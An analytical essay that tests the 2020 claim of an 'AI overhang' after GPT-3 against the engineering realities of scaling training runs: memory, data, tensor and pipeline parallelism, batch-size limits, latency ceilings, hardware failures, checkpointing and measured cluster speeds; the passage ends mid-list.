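# Engineering obstacles to very large training runs, 2020–2022, as evidence on the AI overhang claim

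## The 2020 overhang claim and what a very large training run involves

An AI overhang is a state in which people could already build far more capable AI with existing resources but have not done so. Writers on AI risk worry about overhangs because once somebody decides to spend the money, capability may jump instead of climbing gradually, leaving everyone else little time to adapt. In the summer of 2020, some of these writers argued that the world was in an overhang. Their evidence was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced in May, and their reasoning was mostly about money. It is a separate question whether engineers could have built something a hundred times larger as fast as these writers expected.

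Earlier, AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) used the term for a situation in which the world already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone writes the software, so that one such system would soon become many. That definition is about running AI, whereas the 2020 argument was about training it. Usage later drifted so far that *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) found no consensus definition. The post suggested that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. That fits the 2020 debate well, and most of the engineering questions are about how quickly this could be done.

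GPT-3 predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about ten times as many as any comparable model had at the time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt, and that its prediction error continued the smooth downward curve traced by smaller models. Its training run, the single continuous process of fitting those parameters to data, processed 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and used about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers).

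OpenAI did this work on V100s, a type of accelerator (a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks) made by Nvidia. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion FLOP per second on each chip, against an advertised peak of 125 trillion. That is a utilisation of about 20%, and it implies roughly 400 chip-years of work. The paper also lists the run as 10,000 chips for 14.8 days, but the real run probably used fewer chips for longer, so the chip-years figure is more reliable. Ten thousand chips is the size of the whole supercomputer that Microsoft announced in May 2020 as built exclusively for OpenAI, whereas Brown and colleagues mention using only part of a Microsoft cluster. The 14.8 days is also exactly the time that 10,000 chips would need to do the total arithmetic at the measured speed.

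### Jones's argument

Andy Jones made the most explicit statement of the claim in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, published on the forum LessWrong in July 2020. His argument has three premises.

The first is that GPT-3 was cheap. Jones put the computing cost at $5 million and guessed at another $10 million for labour. The $5 million assumes about 500 V100s at $10,000 each, written off over a year. *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), from Lambda, a company that rents out such chips, had reached $4.6 million by pricing 355 chip-years at the lowest cloud rate it could find. Lambda assumed 28 trillion FLOP per second per chip. At the speed OpenAI measured, the same rate gives a little over $5 million, so Jones's estimate holds up. Jones compared this cost with the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and as much again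 on capital investment, very roughly $100 billion a year in all. A run a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would cost $500 million at the same price. Jones thought $1 billion or more was entirely plausible, and noted that Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising money in rounds of $2 billion for a technology further from market.

Jones also thought the price could fall a long way. His $5 million figure is about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for a day. For a consumer graphics card running at its advertised peak speed, he calculated $25. He treated this as a floor and suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching it, since otherwise GPT-3 would have appeared sooner. Measured utilisation partly supports his suspicion. If a chip runs at a fifth of its peak speed, the cost rises from $25 to $125, excluding networking.

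His second premise is that performance would keep improving with scale. Jones said this was less certain than the funding. OpenAI's earlier work on scaling had suggested that the trend would break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used about 3,640, so a successor a hundred times larger would use about 36 times the compute at which the trend was expected to fail. One commenter under the post concluded that GPT-3 was already close to the limit. Another replied that the estimate was very vague, anywhere from 10,000 to a million, and that GPT-3's ability to read longer passages had probably raised the limit. Better engineering can't settle this dispute, which is about data and learning. But the overhang claim depends on this premise too, because an overhang requires the larger model to be much more capable as well as larger.

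The third premise is that GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar firms, "with timelines measured in months". Jones thought this required only that technology executives stop treating language research as an appealing side project and start working out how many quarters it would take to make a profit.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen accepts the first two premises and doubts the third. Branwen thought models with trillions of parameters would need "merely thousands of GPUs" and budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million, but believed that OpenAI's rivals lacked the conviction to build them. Within nine months Jones partly agreed, writing that persuading the people with the budgets was harder than he had thought. The essay says little about engineering difficulty and is mostly optimistic about it, claiming that larger networks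 learn faster, better and more stably. But it also says GPT-3 used an architecture from early 2018 largely because the software around it was already debugged, which is a small sign that even the leading team valued working infrastructure.

The argument contains two claims: that the ability to train a far more capable model already existed, and that someone would use it within months. An obstacle can make the second claim false even if the first is true.

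### The constraints Jones listed himself

Jones listed things other than money that might hold such projects back. He thought thin profits and the cost of running the finished models were unlikely to matter much. He would also have been surprised if text ran short, even though GPT-3 scaled up a thousandfold would need about 10 trillion tokens. Two items on the list are directly about engineering.

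One constraint is "bandwidth and latency", or how much data the links between chips can carry per second and how long a message takes to arrive. Jones wrote that networking 500,000 V100s is an entirely different challenge from networking 500. He said he didn't "know enough about distributed training" to say whether the constraint was sensible or dumb, but he thought it might be serious. He thought people could probably design algorithms around it, though validating those algorithms might take longer than months.

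Going from 500 chips to 500,000 is a thousandfold increase, ten times the hundredfold increase in his headline claim. The starting figure is also too low, because 500 chips would have been enough for GPT-3 only if OpenAI had been willing to wait a year. A two-month run would have occupied about 2,400 V100s, so the team had very likely already got past the easy end of the range.

At the upper end, the hardware needed depends on the timetable as much as on the size of the run. A run with a hundred times GPT-3's compute would take about 40,000 V100-years at the measured speed, so a company would have needed about 160,000 V100s running together to finish in three months. Microsoft's new machine for OpenAI, which it ranked among the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world, had 10,000 GPUs and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second for each server. The whole machine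 would have needed about four years to complete the run. Newer chips would shorten that, but with the V100s in Jones's estimate, a company would have had to build a much bigger machine before starting a three-month run.

Jones's other engineering constraint is the supply of hardware. He estimated that the chips needed to train GPT-3, if bought outright and used for a year, would make up about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. A project 100 times larger would therefore take a full quarter's sales, and he expected several companies attempting one at once to saturate the supply. Nvidia could have more chips made, but probably not within months.

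By Jones's own argument, then, both constraints cast more doubt on his timetable than on the overhang. He had no data from large runs to estimate how much more.

### One step of a training run

Networks, failures and unstable arithmetic all matter because of the procedure that a training run repeats. OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022) outlines this procedure, and the numbers come from GPT-3.

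A training step begins with a batch of text, which for GPT-3 was 3.2 million tokens. In the forward pass, the chips run this text through the model's layers, which consist mostly of multiplications by large matrices of parameters. At each position in the text, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The chips then compute the loss, a single number that measures how bad the predictions were. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so perfect prediction would give a loss of zero.

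Next, in the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which measures, for each of the 175 billion parameters, how a slight change would affect the loss. An optimiser then moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients for every parameter, so training requires storing considerably more than the model itself.

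Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Multiplying six by 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens gives the run's total of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, to within rounding. At 3.2 million tokens per step, the run took more than 90,000 steps. Engineers can divide the work within a step among more chips, but they cannot run the steps in parallel because each one starts from the parameters the previous step produced.

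Dividing a training step among chips requires them to exchange data over a network. In the simplest arrangement, each chip or group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch. Before updating their copies, the chips must average their gradients so that the copies stay the same. OpenAI describes this as a blocking operation, meaning that all the chips wait until it is finished. The amount of data to move grows with the number of copies and the size of the model. Some schemes let chips continue without waiting, but they make the model learn less from each batch, and in practice people mostly accept the wait. A model as large as GPT-3 adds a second kind of traffic. It does not fit in one chip's memory, so Brown and colleagues had to split it over several chips, which must pass intermediate results to one another during each step.

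The slowest chip therefore limits the speed of all the others, and one failed chip can stop thousands. Engineers periodically save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and the optimiser's state from which the run can resume. (OpenAI's guide also uses "checkpointing" for an unrelated technique that saves memory by recalculating intermediate results.) After a crash, the team loses the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to find the fault and restart.

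Checkpoints do not help with a mistake that nobody notices. Brown and colleagues discovered that a bug had left some of their test questions in the training text, but they did not retrain the model because it would have cost too much. That is somewhat at odds with the premise that $5 million was nothing. It may have been nothing to Google, but the team that had done the work would not pay it twice. Patterson and colleagues add that getting the set-up right often takes many attempts, which the cost of the final run does not include.

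### Four things an obstacle can be

The difficulty of training large models is, by itself, weak evidence about an overhang. It is more useful to know what each difficulty did to a run, so the categories below group difficulties by their effect. They are only a way to match the engineers' records to Jones's claim, and neither he nor the engineers proposed them.

Some obstacles raise the cost of a run above the ideal by some factor. Low utilisation is the clearest example. OpenAI achieved 20%, but Jones's $5 million figure already assumed a speed close to the one OpenAI measured, so only a further loss between GPT-3's size and a hundred times that size would count against him. If that loss doubled the cost, the bill would rise from $500 million to $1 billion, which Jones had already allowed for, and a company that kept to $500 million could still train a model fifty times larger than GPT-3.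 A doubling would therefore barely weaken the hundredfold claim. The cost would have to rise by a factor of ten or twenty before it looked large beside a budget of $100 billion.

A delay is the calendar time that must pass before a run of a given size can succeed, whatever the budget. People may have to write software, build a data centre or wait for chips. Jones later took eighteen months as the outer limit of "measured in months", so a two-year delay would refute his timetable. The overhang would still exist, since the resources would be available and unused, but it would be less alarming because outsiders would have two years in which they might notice what is coming.

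The most damaging finding would be a size ceiling, a scale above which an obstacle prevents useful training at any price. Extra chips might add nothing because they spend all their time waiting for one another, or the loss might diverge in every model beyond a certain size. A ceiling below a hundred times GPT-3 would refute both the timetable and the overhang as Jones described it, but one at a thousand times would refute neither. One commenter on his post suggested getting around a ceiling by training many smaller models and combining their answers, but conceded that this might not work as well as one big model.

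Finally, an obstacle may be an entry barrier, which stops some organisations but not the leading ones. An entry barrier weakens Jones's scenario in which several companies rush in together, but it does little to weaken the overhang claim, which requires only one capable and willing organisation. Entry barriers are also easy to mistake for ceilings. When a team new to such work struggles with a run the size of GPT-3, size itself cannot be the limit, because OpenAI had already trained a model that large.

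## What calculation shows about spreading one model over thousands of chips

Anyone who knows a model's size and the hardware's speed can estimate roughly how large several of these obstacles are. The estimates are good enough to separate obstacles that make a run more expensive from those that could stop it.

### Memory

Parameters take up only a small part of the memory that training needs. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counted 16 bytes per parameter for the usual method, mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser. The chips do most of the arithmetic in fp16, a 16-bit number format, so a parameter and its gradient take two bytes each. Adding up many tiny changes requires more precision, so Adam also keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two 32-bit running averages, which take another twelve bytes. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still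 uses this count.

For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters this comes to 2.8 terabytes. The larger version of the V100 holds 32 gigabytes, so one copy of the training state fills 88 of them. The count can be checked against the checkpoints of BLOOM, an open model of almost the same size. Checkpoints leave out the gradients, so by the same count, each should take up about 2.5 terabytes. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives the actual size as 2.3 terabytes.

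Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that activations for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters take 60 gigabytes with a batch of 32 passages, more than twice as much as the training state. Engineers usually discard most of the activations and recompute them when needed, which cuts the 60 gigabytes to about 8 and adds a third to the arithmetic.

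A company with a hundred times GPT-3's compute could train a model of 17.5 trillion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens. Or it could follow the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind's Chinchilla work recommended in 2022, which gives about 510 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The training state would be 280 terabytes for the first model and 8 terabytes for the second. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and a later version held 80 gigabytes. The company would need 3,500 of those to store the larger model's training state, but far more to train it at a reasonable speed. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 1,024 A100s could train GPT-3 in 34 days. At that rate, a run with a hundred times the compute would occupy about 39,000 A100s for three months. Memory is therefore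 not a limit at this size, as long as the software can spread the model across the chips.

### Copies and shards

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes its own share of the batch. The copies then average their gradients, usually with an operation called an all-reduce, which has two phases. Each chip first collects and adds up the values for its own slice of the gradient, then sends the finished slice to the others. Each phase moves about one number per parameter through each chip, so the whole operation moves about two. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the exact figure as 2(*N* − 1)/*N* for *N* chips, which hardly changes once *N* is large. So adding copies puts almost no extra load on each chip's link.

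Plain data parallelism wastes memory, because every chip stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. On 32-gigabyte V100s it fails at about 1.4 billion parameters. ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues developed at Microsoft, removes the duplication by sharding, in three stages:

- Each chip keeps only its share of the optimiser's twelve bytes. With many chips, memory falls from 16 bytes per parameter to little more than four.
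- Each chip also keeps only its share of the gradients, which brings memory down to about two bytes per parameter. Neither this change nor the previous one adds traffic. Halfway through an all-reduce each chip already holds one finished slice of the gradient, so it can update the matching parameters and send those out instead.
- Each chip keeps only its share of the parameters as well. The chips fetch each layer just before using it, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass, and then discard it. Memory now falls in proportion to the number of chips, while traffic rises by half, from two numbers per parameter to three.

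Facebook's FSDP (fully sharded data parallel) works in the same way as the last stage.

In the version of their paper from May 2020, the month GPT-3 appeared, Rajbhandari and colleagues pointed out that with full sharding, a trillion parameters would fit on 1,024 V100s at 16 gigabytes each. They also wrote that training such a model on that many chips would probably take more than a year, and that doing it in a reasonable time would require a machine that could perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. So engineers at Microsoft, which was building OpenAI's supercomputer, thought they had solved the memory problem and lacked only a big enough machine. That is fairly close to Jones's view that only the money was lacking, except that a machine also takes time to build.

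### Splitting layers and stacking them

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several chips. Each chip multiplies by its own part of a matrix, and the chips must combine their partial results with an all-reduce before the next operation can start. *Megatron-LM* (2019), Nvidia's training software, uses two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For a micro-batch of *b* passages, each *s* tokens long, a layer of width *h* and *t* chips, each chip must send 8*bsh*(*t* − 1)/*t* numbers per layer over the two passes.

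The time chips spend exchanging data depends heavily on which links carry it. A host is a single server, usually with eight accelerator chips. Chips in the same host communicate over short, fast links, while traffic between hosts goes through network cards and switches.

| | V100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 125 | 312 |
| Link inside a host, per chip, each way (GB per second) | 150 | 300 |
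| Network between hosts, per chip, each way (GB per second) | 6.25 | 25 |
| Inside link compared with network | 24 times | 12 times |

The V100 network figure comes from the cluster that Rajbhandari and colleagues used, where 16 chips shared 800 gigabits per second. Narayanan and colleagues had one network card of 200 gigabits per second for each A100. Nvidia's figures for the links inside a host are twice those used here because they count both directions. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) also counts both.

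If eight V100s share one GPT-3 layer, which is 12,288 numbers wide, and process a passage of 2,048 tokens, the arithmetic takes about 22 milliseconds at peak speed, and each chip has to send about 350 megabytes. Sending that data takes a little over 2 milliseconds inside one host. It would take 56 milliseconds if the chips were in eight different hosts, and they would spend most of their time waiting. For A100s, the arithmetic takes 9 milliseconds, and the transfer takes 1 millisecond inside a host and 14 between hosts. This is why engineers usually kept tensor parallelism inside one host. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two hosts, the V100s ran at less than 5% of their peak.

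This problem eases as models grow. The arithmetic in a layer increases with the square of its width, while the traffic increases only in proportion to the width. Doubling a layer's width therefore halves the ratio of communication time to arithmetic time.

Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication than tensor parallelism. It divides the layers into consecutive stages on separate hosts, and only the results at the boundary between two stages cross the network. For GPT-3, that is about 50 megabytes per passage in each direction. Tensor parallelism would send about twenty times as much for a stage of six layers.

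The drawback is idle time. If a whole batch went through the pipeline in one piece, only one stage would work at a time, so engineers split the batch into *m* micro-batches and feed them in one after another. With *p* stages, the last stage still has to wait for the first micro-batch to pass through the *p* − 1 stages before it, and the first stage has to wait just as long for the gradients to come back. Each stage is idle for the time *p* − 1 micro-batches take and busy for the time *m* take, so the idle time is (*p* − 1)/*m* of the busy time. For 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, this is 15/64, or 23%.

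Narayanan and colleagues reduced the idle time by giving each host several separate groups of layers, for example layers 1–2 and 9–10 instead of layers 1–4. Using *v* groups per host divides the idle time by *v* but multiplies the traffic between stages by *v*. Their schedule also needs at least as many micro-batches as stages.

Their general advice was to use tensor parallelism inside each host, add pipeline stages until the model fits, and spend the remaining chips on data parallelism. If *H* hosts are arranged as *d* copies of the pipeline, and a batch has *S* passages with one passage per micro-batch, each pipeline has *H*/*d* stages and receives *S*/*d* micro-batches. Its idle time is then (*H* − *d*)/*S*. Since *d* is usually much smaller than *H*, this is roughly the number of hosts divided by the number of passages in the batch. GPT-3's batch of 3.2 million tokens contained about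 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the 23% in the example corresponds to about 390 hosts, or 3,100 chips.

The hundredfold run would need about 4,800 hosts of A100s. With GPT-3's batch, the hosts would be idle for about three times as long as they worked, so the run would cost about four times as much as one with no idle time. Full sharding would avoid the pipeline but would still leave hosts idle, because each host needs at least one passage to work on and GPT-3's batch has only 1,560. The company would need a much bigger batch.

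### How large a batch can be

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all possible text. When the batch is small, doubling it improves this estimate enough to roughly halve the number of training steps. Once the estimate is precise, adding more text to the batch barely helps. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), from OpenAI, calls this turning point the critical batch size and finds that the noise in the gradient predicts it to within about an order of magnitude.

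In that model, a run with batch size *B* needs *S*ₘᵢₙ(1 + *B*꜀/*B*) steps, where *B*꜀ is the critical batch size and *S*ₘᵢₙ is the number of steps an unlimited batch would need. A run at the critical size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of text, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes as a roughly optimal trade-off between time and compute. At ten times the critical size, the run takes 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum text. The tenfold larger batch saves 45% of the steps but multiplies the compute by 5.5, which limits how far data parallelism can grow.

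How far the batch can grow depends on how the critical size changes in larger runs. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers related the critical size to the loss, so that better models could use larger batches. But *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that it depends mostly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes an earlier fit of 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens for a run on *D* tokens. For GPT-3 this gives 5.7 million tokens, so OpenAI's batch of 3.2 million was not far below the critical size.

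For 10 trillion tokens, the same formula gives a critical batch size of about 30 million tokens. This is a long extrapolation, because the formula comes from a model of only 302 million parameters. If it holds, the 510-billion-parameter run could use batches of about 14,400 passages, and idle time would fall from three times the working time to about a third of it. Giving each host three groups of layers would cut idle time to about a tenth of the working time. The 17.5-trillion-parameter model would be idle for about 1.7 times its working time, because training on 300 billion tokens would limit it to GPT-3's critical batch size. Engineers would probably have to spread each layer over several hosts, which the model's wider layers would make more practical.

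*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size is close to zero at the start of a run, then rises quickly and levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them gets around this problem. On a model with a billion parameters, this method reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer steps. It requires no new hardware, only know-how, which takes time to acquire but doesn't limit how large a run can be.

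### Where the ceiling is

Training steps must run one after another, so the minimum time for each step also limits how fast a run can go. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, derives this minimum. A heavily divided model needs at least four matrix multiplications in sequence for each layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each has a delay of about 9 microseconds however little data it involves. With 120 layers, a step takes at least about 4 milliseconds.

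A model of *N* parameters trained on 20*N* tokens takes 20*N*/*B* steps. If the run lasts *T* seconds and the model has *L* layers, with a delay of *τ* for each multiplication, then

*N* ≤ *TB* / (80*Lτ*).

In a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. More chips would not raise this limit, because they would not shorten the delays. But training a model that large would take about 600,000 times the compute of the hundredfold run. Even with GPT-3's batch size, the 510-billion-parameter run would have 2.4 seconds for each step, more than 500 times the minimum step time.

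Bandwidth becomes a problem at much smaller scales. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs and estimated the size at which utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain: 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for V100s, 3 × 10²⁸ for A100s and 2 × 10²⁸ for the later H100, whose arithmetic speed had increased more than the speed of its connections. The hundredfold run, at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is a hundredth of the V100 limit and a thousandth of the A100 limit.

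These figures are very uncertain. In the simplified version of the calculation, the maximum compute scales with the square of the batch size and the inverse square of the number of layers, and the authors trust that estimate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. At the pessimistic end of that range, V100s have no margin left. Even then, the run would only be more expensive, because adding chips still speeds it up when bandwidth is the bottleneck, although ten times as many chips work at roughly half the utilisation. The simulation also rests on optimistic assumptions about software, since it tries every possible way of dividing the model and includes pipeline schedules that nobody had published by 2022.

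Newer evidence mostly points to higher limits. The 10²⁸ figures assume that the critical batch size grows slowly with compute. With the faster growth measured in the 2024 batch-size study, utilisation on H100s starts to drop at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and larger batches also raise the latency ceiling. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* considers the latency wall alongside power, chips and data, and concludes that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Such runs would be more than 6,000 times the size of the one Jones had in mind.

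### Failures

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that chips never fail, which is optimistic for a machine with thousands of hosts. If each host fails independently at a rate of *r* failures per day, *H* hosts together fail *Hr* times per day on average, so the average time between interruptions is 1/(*Hr*) days and halves when the number of hosts doubles.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, tested this law on eleven months of records from two A100 clusters at Meta. The law fitted well for jobs of more than 32 GPUs. One cluster had 6.5 failures per thousand host-days and the other 2.34. At the higher rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would average 1.8 hours between failures. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 56.2 hours between failures on a cluster of 504 GPUs. If each host had eight GPUs, that is 6.8 failures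 per thousand host-days, almost the same as the higher Meta rate.

At those two rates, 4,800 hosts would run for between 46 minutes and about two hours before a failure. At the speed OpenAI measured, the run would need 160,000 V100s, which would fill 20,000 hosts. At the higher failure rate, there would be a failure every 11 minutes.

How much this costs depends on how often the run saves a checkpoint. Suppose saving takes *δ* minutes, the interval between checkpoints is *T* and the average time between failures is *M*. The share of time that goes on saving is *δ*/*T*. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share lost to failures is *T*/2*M*. The total is smallest when

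*T* = √(2*δM*).

This formula dates from 1974, and engineers still use it. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives it again and adds corrections for slow restarts and for faults that take time to detect. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a similar calculation for the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, whose developers saved checkpoints every 48 minutes. On a modest cluster, choosing the wrong interval doesn't matter much. For much of its training, the 504-GPU run saved about a third as often as the formula recommends, and the work it lost to failures came to only 2 to 3% of its time.

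Failures would add far more to the cost of the hundredfold run. With 46 minutes between failures and 5 minutes to save a checkpoint, the best interval between checkpoints is 21 minutes. If restarting also takes 5 minutes, only a little over half of the time goes to useful training, according to the approximation that Kokolis and colleagues use. Cutting the save to 10 seconds would raise this to about 80%. On paper, failures would multiply the cost by somewhere between 1.2 and 1.9, depending mostly on how good the checkpointing software is.

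The multiplier becomes a ceiling on machine size when a restart takes as long as the average time between failures. Kokolis and colleagues give 5 to 20 minutes for a restart. A machine that fails every 11 minutes and takes 20 to restart would make hardly any progress, and enlarging it would make things worse. *SPARe* (2026), a proposal for runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, treats restarts as the main cost at that scale, while Epoch AI says that failures "pose no fundamental limits to scaling". Both views are reasonable because engineers can raise the ceiling with faster restarts and better hardware checks, though that work would have delayed anyone starting in 2020.

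### Possible on paper

Erdil and Besiroglu used the same simulator to estimate the largest run possible in 2012 with the type of consumer graphics card that trained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. They estimated 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, three times the hundredfold run, using 16 million cards that would have cost about $5 billion. But nobody in 2012 had the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, or software that could run one training job on 16 million cards. If physical possibility and a large budget were enough for an overhang, the world would already have been in one for eight years when Jones wrote his post.

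Calculation can rule out, by a wide margin, a bandwidth or latency limit near a hundred times GPT-3's size, but it cannot show whether the loss would keep falling smoothly in a model that large or how long the software would take to write. The inputs also vary more than they appear to. On Meta's larger cluster, the failure rate moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 per thousand host-days within a year, and while engineers were bringing the cluster into service, bad links reduced the network's bandwidth by as much as 50 to 75%. Failures were not fully independent. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 faulty hosts across the two clusters that kept breaking jobs, and detecting and removing such hosts cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%.

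They also describe how long it took to build the clusters, which had 16,000 and 8,000 A100s. Meta chose mature, standard components to save time, which cut the wait to "only 1.5 years". Jones later set himself the same eighteen-month limit for a run that would have needed more A100s than both clusters combined.

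## Measured training speed on large clusters

Between 2019 and 2022, engineers at Nvidia and Microsoft measured how fast their software trained models of 1 billion to 20 trillion parameters, rather than calculating the speed a cluster could reach with ideal software. If speed had dropped sharply on the larger clusters, training runs might have been near a size limit, or the hundredfold run might have cost far more than Jones's $500 million.

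### Growing the model with the cluster

In a strong-scaling test, engineers run the same job on more chips and measure how much sooner it finishes. In a weak-scaling test, the job grows with the cluster, so each chip has about the same amount to do. Ideally, the speed per chip stays constant. Weak scaling is more relevant to the overhang question, because the point of a bigger cluster was to train a bigger model.

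Nvidia's team made its training job bigger by enlarging the model, rather than the batch as engineers usually do. *Megatron-LM* explains that a bigger batch doesn't help with a model that is too large for one chip, and can make the model learn less well. The baseline, a model of 1.2 billion parameters on a single V100, ran at 39 trillion FLOP per second, or 30% of the chip's peak. The largest test used 8.3 billion parameters and 512 V100s, arranged as 64 copies of the model with eight chips each. Together, the chips did 15.1 quadrillion FLOP per second, or 29.5 trillion each.

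Going from one chip to 512 therefore reduced the speed per chip by about a quarter. Nearly all of this loss came from splitting the model, since eight chips holding a single copy already ran at 77% of the baseline speed per chip. Adding the other 63 copies lowered that by a few more percentage points, which fits the calculation that extra copies add almost no traffic to each chip's link.

Nvidia also trained a model of this size for 300,000 steps, which took about nine days at the speed the paper reports. The run used only about a fortieth of GPT-3's compute.

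### A trillion parameters on 3,072 chips

In April 2021, nine months after Jones's post, Narayanan and colleagues published a much larger weak-scaling test on A100s. These are four of its ten configurations:

| Parameters (billion) | A100s | Passages per batch | Trillion FLOP per second per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 32 | 512 | 137 | 44% |
| 18.4 | 256 | 1,024 | 135 | 43% |
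| 145.6 | 1,536 | 2,304 | 148 | 47% |
| 1,008 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 163 | 52% |

Chips ran faster in the largest configurations than in the smallest, because larger models have larger matrices, which chips multiply more efficiently, and communication time did not grow much in comparison. The batch size for the trillion-parameter model was also realistic. It was 6.3 million tokens, close to the roughly 7 million that the formula for the critical batch size gives for the 450 billion training tokens the team thought such a model would need.

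The team did not train the trillion-parameter model on those tokens. Every step involves the same amount of arithmetic whether or not the model is learning anything, so engineers can estimate the length of a full run by timing a few steps and multiplying. At the measured speed, one step takes about 100 seconds, so the full run of about 71,500 steps would take 84 days, while a ten-step speed test would take 17 minutes.

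The same paper includes a strong-scaling test that shows how much depended on the choice of software. Nvidia's team timed a model of GPT-3's size with a fixed batch, using either full sharding alone or their own combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. From the speeds, they estimated how long training on 300 billion tokens would take:

| A100s | Full sharding alone | Combined method |
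|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days |

With full sharding alone, the second doubling of the cluster saved no time. Each of the 1,536 chips had only one passage to process, which was too little work to keep it busy while it fetched parameters. Anyone relying on this method would have hit this limit with a model the size of GPT-3, at least with that batch size and network. A team could get past the limit by switching to better software, which Nvidia released as open source. The comparison is a little unfair to sharding, because engineers can combine it with tensor parallelism, as Meta later did.

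A poor mix of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the training speed. Merging small operations to reduce memory access raised the speed of the GPT-3-sized model by 19%. A team without this knowledge might have paid twice as much for the same run, but could still have completed it.

The hundredfold run would need about 39,000 A100s for three months, thirteen times as many chips as Nvidia used in its largest test. *MegaScale* (2024) later reported tests of ByteDance's training system on up to 12,288 GPUs. The system trained a 175-billion-parameter model up to 1.34 times as fast as Nvidia's software, and it was still faster when using all 12,288 GPUs. There was still no sign of a limit on cluster size, although the largest test used only about a third of the chips required.

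### Twenty trillion parameters on 512 chips

Microsoft's engineers tested how large a model would fit on a cluster of fixed size. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) moved most of the training state from the chips' memory to the hosts' ordinary memory and solid-state drives. The software fetched each piece shortly before a chip needed it, while the chip was working on something else. On 512 V100s, this made room for a model with 32 trillion parameters, compared with about 650 billion for the usual combination of methods.

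Each chip reached up to 49 trillion FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak. Speed fell to 43 trillion with a model of 10 trillion parameters and 34 trillion with one of 20 trillion. The team attributed the last drop to a shortage of ordinary memory, which left room for only a tiny batch on each chip.

Less than a year after Jones's post, engineers could run training steps on a model of 20 trillion parameters, slightly more than a hundred times the size of GPT-3 and so about the size he had in mind. But at that speed, 512 chips would need more than 65 years to train it on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Rajbhandari and colleagues acknowledged that training such models in a reasonable time "still requires massive leaps in compute". They also did not test the network of a machine large enough to do so.

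### Two ways of counting arithmetic

Utilisation figures from different teams are hard to compare, because some include work that the chips do twice. Recomputing activations, for instance, raises the count from about six operations per parameter per token to about eight. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), from Nvidia, defines two measures:

- Model FLOPs utilisation counts only the arithmetic that one forward and one backward pass require, divided by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time.
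- Hardware FLOPs utilisation counts everything the chips actually do, including recomputation.

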